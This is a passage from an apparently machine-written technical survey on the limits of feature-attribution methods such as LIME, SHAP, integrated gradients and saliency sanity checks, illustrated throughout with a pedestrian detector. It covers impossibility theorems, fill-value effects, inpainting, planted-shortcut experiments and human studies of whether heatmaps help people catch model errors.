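With 50 superpixels, the default kernel, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this comes to more than 10⁴² copies, not counting the constants that the formula omits. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 copies gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. The theorem therefore guarantees that a limit exists, but an engineer can't use it to work out how many copies a street scene needs.

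The limit has a simple form when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

βⱼ = 2 × [ mean score of the copies that show superpixel j − mean score of all copies ]

For the head in the three-part pedestrian, this is 2 × (0.525 − 0.375) = 0.300, the same coefficient as in the equal-weight fit.

To see whether such a number makes sense, Garreau and Mardaoui applied the formula to an easily understood model, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is present and hidden superpixels turn black. If one superpixel contains the whole shape, it gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel, and the rest get about 0.

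The ranking is still correct, but the coefficients shrink quickly, from 0.5 each for two superpixels to about 0.002 each for ten. Exact Shapley values for ten would be 0.1 each, because they have to add up to 1. Only about one in 1,000 random copies would show all ten superpixels together, so sampling noise could easily hide the result. The same problem would arise with a detector that needs many parts of a pedestrian at once. The formula also gives a superpixel containing a sliver of the shape as much credit as one containing most of it, so a patch of pavement that includes the tip of a shoe could rank as high as the leg.

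The limit also depends on the fill value. For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number λ and adds up the results, the coefficient of superpixel j is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ × (original value of pixel u − fill value of pixel u),

summed over the pixels in the superpixel. If the fill resembles the original, the coefficient is close to zero however large the λs are. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this on a digit with a black corner. The model had large λs there, but with a black fill LIME gave the corner a coefficient of zero. A pedestrian in a plain dark coat at night would be a bad case for the default setting, because the mean colour of the coat looks much like the coat.

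Garreau and Mardaoui didn't derive such results for deep networks, but they did check how far the linear formula carries over. They compared LIME's five highest-ranked superpixels with those from integrated gradients, summed over the same superpixels. For a nearly linear model, the two lists should agree. They measured agreement as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, two much deeper image classifiers. Random lists would score about 0.05. The formula is therefore still somewhat informative for large classifiers, but much less so than for simple models.

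### Why SHAP values don't predict the effect of a change

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a pedestrian's score would rise or fall if her coat were slightly lighter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values can't reliably answer questions of this kind. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

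- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline (a single fill value or a set of background images).
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

An invented example with one feature, the coat's brightness, shows why these properties don't help. The coat's brightness is 0.5 in the photograph, and the black fill's is 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

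| Detector | Score at 0 (fill) | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 (photograph) | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Lightening the coat helps detector A and hurts detector B, yet brightness gets an attribution of zero for both, which an engineer might take to mean that it doesn't matter. Small changes in brightness have no effect on detector C, but brightness gets a large attribution because the detector fails on a black coat.

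The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the engineer considers near the input, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The proof works much like the table. Bilodeau and colleagues adjust a model far from the input, which lets them give it any attribution they like without changing how it behaves nearby.

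Therefore, no rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish two such behaviours can guarantee better results than guessing. In medical testing terms, its specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, a limit that a coin toss also reaches.

This is a worst-case guarantee over all models in the class, and a trained detector need not be a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution does not match the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, both at identifying which direction of change raises the output and at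 detecting whether the output is sensitive to the feature.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that takes the visible features into account, but they haven't proved it. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete, or the plain gradient, which they prove detects sensitivity to small enough changes. In the experiments, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did so on images.

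The image result is limited evidence against LIME, because it doesn't show how well ordinary LIME would predict the effect of hiding a pedestrian's legs. The test changed single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. It used a version of LIME that added noise to pixel values and had no superpixels.

The theorem itself applies more directly to the coat. SHAP with a fixed fill tests the detector on images in which each superpixel is either unchanged or filled in. It never tests the detector on a lighter coat, so the detector could respond to one in any way without changing the SHAP values.

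Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they test random values of it and look for a change. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n queries detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test raises no false alarms. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That is only a few times the 5,000 or 6,000 masks that D-RISE and BSED use for one heatmap, but fifty superpixels would be out of reach.

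An engineer with a specific question needs far fewer altered images. At 10 milliseconds per frame, a detector could process twenty versions of the photograph with progressively lighter coats in 0.2 seconds, and the engineer could use the results to answer the original question for that pedestrian. Making the altered coats look real is the hard part.

### Exact SHAP values that rank features wrongly

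Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, tested how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. They used classifiers small enough to calculate the values exactly, with features that are either 0 or 1 and all inputs equally likely. The software almost never ranked the features in the same order as the exact values. But the exact values also looked wrong in some cases.

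Their standard for "wrong" comes from logic. A set of features guarantees the prediction if the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their present values, whatever values the other features take. If no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee, the set is an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

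Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with only two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. In this version of SHAP, the value of a coalition is the average output over all inputs that match it. With no feature fixed, the average is 0.75. Fixing feature 2 alone gives 1.25, and fixing feature 1 gives 1, with or without feature 2. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

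In another of their examples, a classifier has three features, only one of which is relevant. The relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the two irrelevant ones get 0.083 and −0.5.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs cases in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, and shows that SHAP scores can also fail for regression models whose output cannot jump when the input changes slightly. But these existence proofs don't establish how often a trained pedestrian detector behaves this way.

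The group has changed its mind about the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attributed the flaws entirely to the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each coalition. One repair is to give a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) bases new SHAP scores on a value function of this kind, with few restrictions on the type of model.

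The repair is convincing if the user wants to know which features guarantee the prediction. But the old values are calculated correctly. Feature 2 does affect the output when feature 1 is 0, and its value of 0.25 reflects how much learning feature 2 shifts the average output. The repair would also be hard to apply to a camera image. A visible torso guarantees a detection only if the detector still draws the box for every arrangement of the other pixels, including patterns designed to fool it. Few patches would pass that test, and nobody could check all the arrangements one by one.

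A superpixel with a value of zero on a heatmap can still have large effects on the target score, because it may raise the score in some coalitions and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel out. The software already has those scores, so it could report their spread along with the average.

Image versions of SHAP usually replace each hidden feature with a fixed value, whereas this example averages over all inputs. Using fixed values doesn't remove the problem. If both features are filled with 0, feature 1 gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets 1.0, which is still the wrong order by the logical standard. If feature 1 is filled with 0 and feature 2 with 1, the values become −0.5 and 0, and feature 1 has the larger effect.

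When features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring patches of a pedestrian often do, two equally accurate models may rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete at the same time, where complete means that it ranks every pair of features. The paper includes a machine-checked proof. If the head and torso swap places in the ranking after an engineer retrains a detector, the explanation method may still be working correctly.

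### The fill value changes the answer

The street photographs used to train a detector probably include no people with a flat grey patch in place of the torso. When the score drops on such an image, the drop may come partly from the missing torso and partly from the unfamiliar patch, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

The three-part pedestrian example shows how much can depend on the fill. Suppose the engineer switches to a second fill value and only two of the eight scores change, both for copies with the head hidden and the torso visible. Perhaps the first fill left a hard-edged patch above the shoulders and the second blends in with the street.

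| Visible parts | First fill | Second fill |
|---|---|---|
| torso | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| torso and legs | 0.45 | 0.70 |

| Shapley value | First fill | Second fill |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.292 | 0.175 |
| Torso | 0.417 | 0.525 |
| Legs | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Sum | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The detector and photograph are the same and both sets of values are exact, but the torso now counts three times as much as the head, up from about 1.4 times. An engineer who saw only the first heatmap might conclude that the detector depends heavily on faces and collect more training images of people with covered heads, but the second heatmap gives much less reason to do so.

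Checking local accuracy doesn't expose the problem, since both columns add up to 0.80. Bilodeau and colleagues saw a related effect with integrated gradients, where changing the baseline from all zeros to each feature's minimum generally improved the results. They note that without strong knowledge of the model and the data, a user can't tell in advance which baseline is right.

### Replacing grey patches with realistic ones

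One response is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hidden area with something plausible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) introduced LIME-G, which adds inpainting to LIME. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) used a newer inpainting model, LaMa, in a method called LILI. LILI also hides a narrow margin around each superpixel, but otherwise works like ordinary LIME.

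Lindl and colleagues first tried eight simple fills, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. On a photograph that the classifier labelled "band-aid", LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of the eight, but LILI did. This is one picture, chosen because default LIME failed on it, but it shows that trying more colours doesn't always help.

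They then ran larger comparisons on photographs from ImageNet, explaining the InceptionV3 classifier.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of altered copies from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Explanation quality, mean score (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

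Lindl and colleagues gave LIME-G the same margin as LILI, 3 pixels wide for the quality and time figures and 5 for the agreement figures.

The first row gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images. LILI's copies were much closer to real photographs than LIME's. The older inpainting in LIME-G scored worse than plain colour, so inpainting does not by itself make an image realistic.

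The gain in explanation quality was smaller. The score depends on whether the classifier still recognises the object when the image is cropped to the regions the explanation ranks highest, and smaller crops score better. LILI's advantage over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same classifier probability. This is modest compared with the variation among the 100 test images, where the middle half of LILI's scores spanned about 1.1 points. With a margin of 8 pixels, LIME-G scored slightly better than LILI. LILI's explanations took almost three times as long as LIME's and were slightly less stable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that the lower stability arises because what LaMa paints into one superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

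The margin is needed because inpainting can restore the object it is supposed to remove. In one photograph of rose hips, the hidden area left the edges of the fruit visible, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in, so the classifier's confidence hardly fell. Hiding an extra 8 pixels around the area removed the fruit.

For a pedestrian, a wider margin may not be enough. If the head and legs remain visible, a good inpainting model may well paint a new torso between them. The score would barely change, and the torso would seem unimportant even if the detector relies on it. If the visible head leads the model to paint a body underneath, the head would be credited with the body's effect on the score. Realistic fills therefore replace one source of error with another. Removing the whole person avoids some of this, but it only tests whether the detection depends on the person at all. Lindl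 and colleagues tested an image classifier, and a detector of small, distant people may respond differently.

### What an attribution still tells an engineer

These results do not invalidate the arithmetic of an attribution. If the software runs all eight coalitions of the three-part pedestrian, the Shapley values correctly summarise those eight scores. With 50 superpixels, the Shapley values are estimates from a sample. LIME's coefficients describe the best-fitting line through the copies it made. An engineer can safely report that, with the first fill, revealing the torso raised the score by 0.417 on average over all orders. It is a mistake to treat 0.417 as a prediction about a change the software never tried, such as a darker coat or another street.

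The parked van whose mirror hides the pedestrian's head is another such change. The detector loses her box with the first fill, as before, but keeps it with the second, at a score of 0.70. Neither fill looks like a mirror, so the engineer should run the detector on the photograph with a mirror pasted in or, better, on a new photograph of the scene with the van in place.

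## Experiments in which the right answer was known

The impossibility theorems describe the worst possible models. To test explanations on ordinary models, researchers have built ones whose behaviour they knew in advance. They either plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the explanation points to it, or destroy what a model has learned and check whether its explanations change.

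### A classifier that relied on snow

The paper that introduced LIME contains the best-known experiment with a planted shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

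Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

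| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Almost half of the students had already thought of snow, probably because both mistakes suggested it. Snow also fills big patches of a photograph, which suits a method that hides superpixels. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students never saw explanations of a good classifier, so the experiment can't measure how often LIME would make people distrust one.

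Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text. They trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words in any one review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, although the figure doesn't count words that LIME listed wrongly. Text is also easier to test than a photograph, because deleting a word leaves no grey patch.

In another text experiment, participants compared the explanations of two classifiers that separated Christian from atheist writing. The first scored 94.0% on the usual test set and the second 88.6%. On a separate set of websites, the first fell to 57.3% and the second only to 69.0%, because the first relied more on details such as message headers and authors' names. Participants were good at picking the second from the explanations, even though the usual test scores favored the first.

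### Destroying what the model has learned

A heatmap can only help with debugging if it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways. First, they replaced a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the image and comparing each new heatmap with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heatmap hardly changes in either test, it can't be showing what the original network had learned.

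They tested image classifiers, and every explanation method they used was based on gradients. Neither LIME nor SHAP was among them.

- The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.
- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's.
- Integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, gave a split result. The pattern of positive and negative values lost its resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. But people could still make out the shape of a bird after several more blocks of layers had lost their weights.

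The bird remains visible in the maps because both methods multiply the gradient by the photograph's pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. On a street photograph, such a filter would trace a pedestrian's outline, and an engineer who mistook the result for an explanation might conclude that the detector recognises people by their shape.

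LIME and SHAP have an advantage here because they calculate their values from the model's outputs. If a detector with random weights never returns a box near the pedestrian, the target score is zero for every altered copy of the image, and so are the LIME coefficients and Shapley values. Steps added afterwards, such as Det-LIME's boost for regions near the centre of the box, don't depend on the weights. If the software then scales the colours to the largest value, slight noise could appear as a warm-coloured patch on the pedestrian.

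A few studies have tested methods like SHAP and LIME by randomising part of a network and checking whether the explanation changes. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and computed the rank correlation between the old and new explanations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SHAP had the lowest of the seven correlations, 0.11, against 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that, like D-RISE, hides random parts of an image. Randomising layers cumulatively from the top gave correlations between −0.10 and 0.28, but randomising one particular layer on its own left the map almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.92.

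Telling a trained model from a random one is easy, and an engineer is more likely to be choosing between two detectors that both work. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across models that perform about equally well on the same data. LIME's explanations were nearly identical for all of them. SHAP's varied, but the variation rarely matched real differences in what the models were sensitive to. The paper leaves open whether LIME missed real differences or whether one feature dominated every model. It covers two datasets, so it is unknown whether LIME would also give nearly identical explanations for two different pedestrian detectors.

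### The same check on object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They too used only gradient methods: guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a smoothed version of each that averages over noisy copies of the image. They produced separate maps for the class label and for the box coordinates, which can affect the distance estimate used for braking.

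The weight test used three detectors trained on COCO, and the maps for 15 detections were judged by eye. The criteria included whether the map from the random network looked like the output of an edge detector and whether it still highlighted only the target object. A higher score means the map changed more, as it should.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
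| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions scored the same as the originals. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than the choice of method. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on classifiers, got the top score on EfficientDet-D0. With random weights, Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns, which distorted the numerical comparison because two checkerboards scored as similar even when the pattern had shifted across the image.

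The paper's findings are inconsistent. Its results section says that all the methods pass the weight test, while its conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both tests. But the label test, as described, was run only on SSD detectors trained on sonar images of marine debris, not on EfficientDet-D0. The study still gives engineers reason not to assume that a method that passed on one detector will pass on another, but 15 images are too few to show which combinations of method and detector are safe.

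### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the images used. If a photograph contains a single centred object and little else, even a random network may respond mostly to that object. The maps for the trained and random networks are then similar, which may not be due to a fault in the explanation method.

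Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks had to differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for untrained ones, so the method that had failed in 2018 now passed. For a pedestrian detector, this suggests testing on street scenes with several objects rather than on tight crops of one person. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging, but they worry that a fair version of the test may be so easy that passing it means little.

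Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which goes through two images patch by patch. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. Low similarity counts as success here, which means that a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, and this may account for some of their success.

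Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the top layers are randomized. In a network f(x) = g(φ(x)), let φ be the lower part, which stays intact, and g the upper part, which is randomized. If φ doesn't respond to bare asphalt, the asphalt can't affect the output, whatever g is. A faithful map will therefore assign the asphalt no relevance before or after randomization, so the two maps must agree there.

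One number from the 2020 paper with the SHAP result fits this argument. The highest correlation in its table, 0.49, belongs to leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one feature at a time and records how the model's output changes. LOO can't be ignoring the model, because its scores are calculated directly from that output, yet it would be the worst of the seven methods on a naive reading of the test.

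Binder and colleagues instead covered regions of the image and compared the effect on the output with the maps. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. They conclude that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods. The test is still in use, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the measures of fidelity. It seems most useful for ruling methods out. An engineer can discard a method if its map for an image of a busy street stays the same after every weight in the detector is randomised, but a change in the map shows only that it depends on the detector in some way.

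### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students in the husky experiment had a good chance of guessing the fault before they saw an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

Researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each shortcut accompanied one class in the training data. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many the model then switched to the shortcut's class. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more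 than 85% of the images, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10% for every shortcut.

Four gradient methods produced the heatmaps, again without LIME or SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the similarity for models that relied on the tag, and the second is for normal models that ignored it. All the images contained the tag.

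| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first number in each cell shows that the maps pick out a visible tag that the model uses. The second number, for models that ignore the tag, is nearly as high. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the model ignored the tag. An engineer who took heat on the tag as proof of a fault would have rejected sound models. Both numbers measure structural similarity, which has the weakness described above, and two maps may score as similar only because both are mostly blank. The difference between the two numbers in a cell is therefore more informative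 than their size.

Blur was harder to detect. For models that relied on a blurred background, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

Adebayo and colleagues then simulated a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and has only images without it. They compared the maps of faulty and normal models on such images, reasoning that if the maps look alike, nothing will alert the user. Guided backpropagation's maps were fairly alike, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiments. The other three methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which are weak on the paper's own scale. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods don't reveal unknown shortcuts.

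These numbers are inconclusive because two separately trained models can produce different maps for many harmless reasons. An engineer also seldom has a shortcut-free version of her model for comparison, and a difference between the maps wouldn't identify the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

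The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group had received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| Shown to participants | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
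| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only the warned participants who saw concept scores recommended against the faulty model. Heatmaps lowered the median from "probably recommend" to the middle of the scale. That is a smaller effect than the husky experiment would suggest, but the two experiments used different explanation methods and different shortcuts, so the comparison doesn't show that LIME would have done equally badly here.

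### A driving example: kerbs

Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in a detector's training images stand on or beside a kerb, and the detector has learned to treat an upright shape above a kerb as a person.

An engineer who suspects that a detector relies on kerbs to detect pedestrians can test this. She collects 200 photographs of posts and bollards on open tarmac that the detector correctly ignores, edits a kerb into each, and counts the new pedestrian detections. A count of 180 would be a rate of 90%, above the threshold Adebayo and colleagues used for a faulty model. She can then photograph people crossing roads without kerbs and count how many the detector misses. Neither count requires a heatmap, though one might have prompted her suspicion.

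An engineer who hasn't considered kerbs would start with heatmaps of ordinary pedestrians. If these highlight the bottom of the box, where the shoes, shadow and kerb meet, she would naturally conclude that the detector relies on people's feet. LIME can't separate the three if one superpixel contains them all. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their images while testing a concept-based method, the algorithms isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples. A kerb that runs along the whole street may be even harder to isolate. Accuracy figures won't reveal a reliance on kerbs either if the test images have the same kerbs as the training images.

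She could also make the opposite mistake and blame a kerb that the detector doesn't use. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common belief that methods such as LIME and SHAP highlight features that are informative for the task, and argues that visual salience drives the explanations. It cites a well-known case in which a heatmap for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. The heatmap alone would not have established a shortcut, but the researchers also checked that the watermark was specific to one class. A heatmap that highlights a bright kerb against dark tarmac calls for the same caution, because the kerb is visually salient.

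### Looking for patterns across many images

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a marker to one corner of the training images for a single class. The trained classifier is correct on 98.0% of test images with the marker and 63.0% of those without it. The book then counts how often the hottest point of the heat map falls in that corner.

| | Images with the marker | Images without it |
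|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 96% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 100% | 92% |

The textbook concludes that such tools can reveal a shortcut only if the user knows to check for one. The last figure gives some reason to be more hopeful, because a user who had never heard of the marker might well wonder why the heatmap kept highlighting an empty corner. Reliance on kerbs is harder to notice, because kerbs move around the image with the pedestrians and are rarely absent.

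*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) says that most work on shortcuts examines heatmaps one image at a time. It proposes dividing the images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and comparing different models' rankings with statistical tests. For street scenes, blocks at fixed positions would probably miss the kerbs unless the engineer first cropped each image to the same area around the pedestrian.

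*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) looks for recurring sounds in the explanations of many recordings. Models had learned four of the planted shortcuts. The method described three of them clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a continuous sound when it was wind. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. This is the most encouraging result for finding shortcuts the user doesn't know about, but it may not carry over from sound to street images.

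All of these experiments assume that the model was not built to mislead the explanation methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that someone can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Do heatmaps help people catch errors?

A safety reviewer wants to know when a detector will be wrong. One way to test whether explanations help is to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs. In the procedure *ConSim* (2025) describes, participants first study examples with the model's predictions and, in some conditions, explanations. They then see new examples without predictions or explanations and guess the model's predictions. If heatmaps are useful, people who studied them should guess better than people who saw only the predictions.

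The results for image classifiers have been disappointing. Adebayo and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a network. The heatmaps improved participants' understanding of the model but helped them little in predicting its output on new images. In a large study, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found feature attributions no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

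In HIVE, a 2022 study, participants saw four predictions side by side, each with its own explanation, and had to identify the correct one, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). This is a good test of whether explanations help people catch errors, because participants have no way to choose if a method makes every prediction look convincing. *Sparks of Explainability* objects to evaluations that have to be adapted to each type of explanation, and favors having people predict the model's output, so that the same test can be used for any method.

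Colin and colleagues also ran controlled studies of simulatability with people in 2022, but such studies are hard to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out. Some researchers have therefore replaced the participants with language models, as ConSim does for concept-based explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that these models can bypass the explanations. When they do, a high score is not evidence that the explanations would help a person.

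Other recent work still uses people but gives them an easier task. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient heatmaps gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust in it, but the students did not have to predict errors. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, these ratings measure only plausibility.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested, without human participants, whether heatmaps contain useful information about errors. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per classifier there and at two other sites, in the United States and Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. They then built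 an alarm that used the classifier's confidence to flag likely errors, and checked whether adding the heatmap measure improved it.

Adding the heatmap measure hardly improved the alarm. Chapagai and colleagues scored the alarm by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision. The heatmap measure never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For one of the two classifiers, it made the alarm worse at a new hospital, because the relation between well-placed heat and correct answers had reversed. The researchers recommend monitoring confidence instead.

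The study's X-ray classifiers always return an answer, and it doesn't test LIME or SHAP on detectors. But a car maker taking a pedestrian detector to a new country faces a similar problem. A rule such as "distrust any detection whose heatmap highlights areas outside the person", tuned on streets at home, could stop working or even backfire abroad. The maker would have to check the rule against labelled images from the new streets. Confidence scores are easier to monitor, but they can't flag a pedestrian for whom the detector returned no box.

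## Deletion tests on object detectors

The deletion test is a common way to check a heatmap against a detector's behaviour. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the target score falls. Engineers need such a check for ordinary detectors because, unlike researchers who have planted a shortcut, they don't know what a correct explanation should show.

### Deletion and insertion curves

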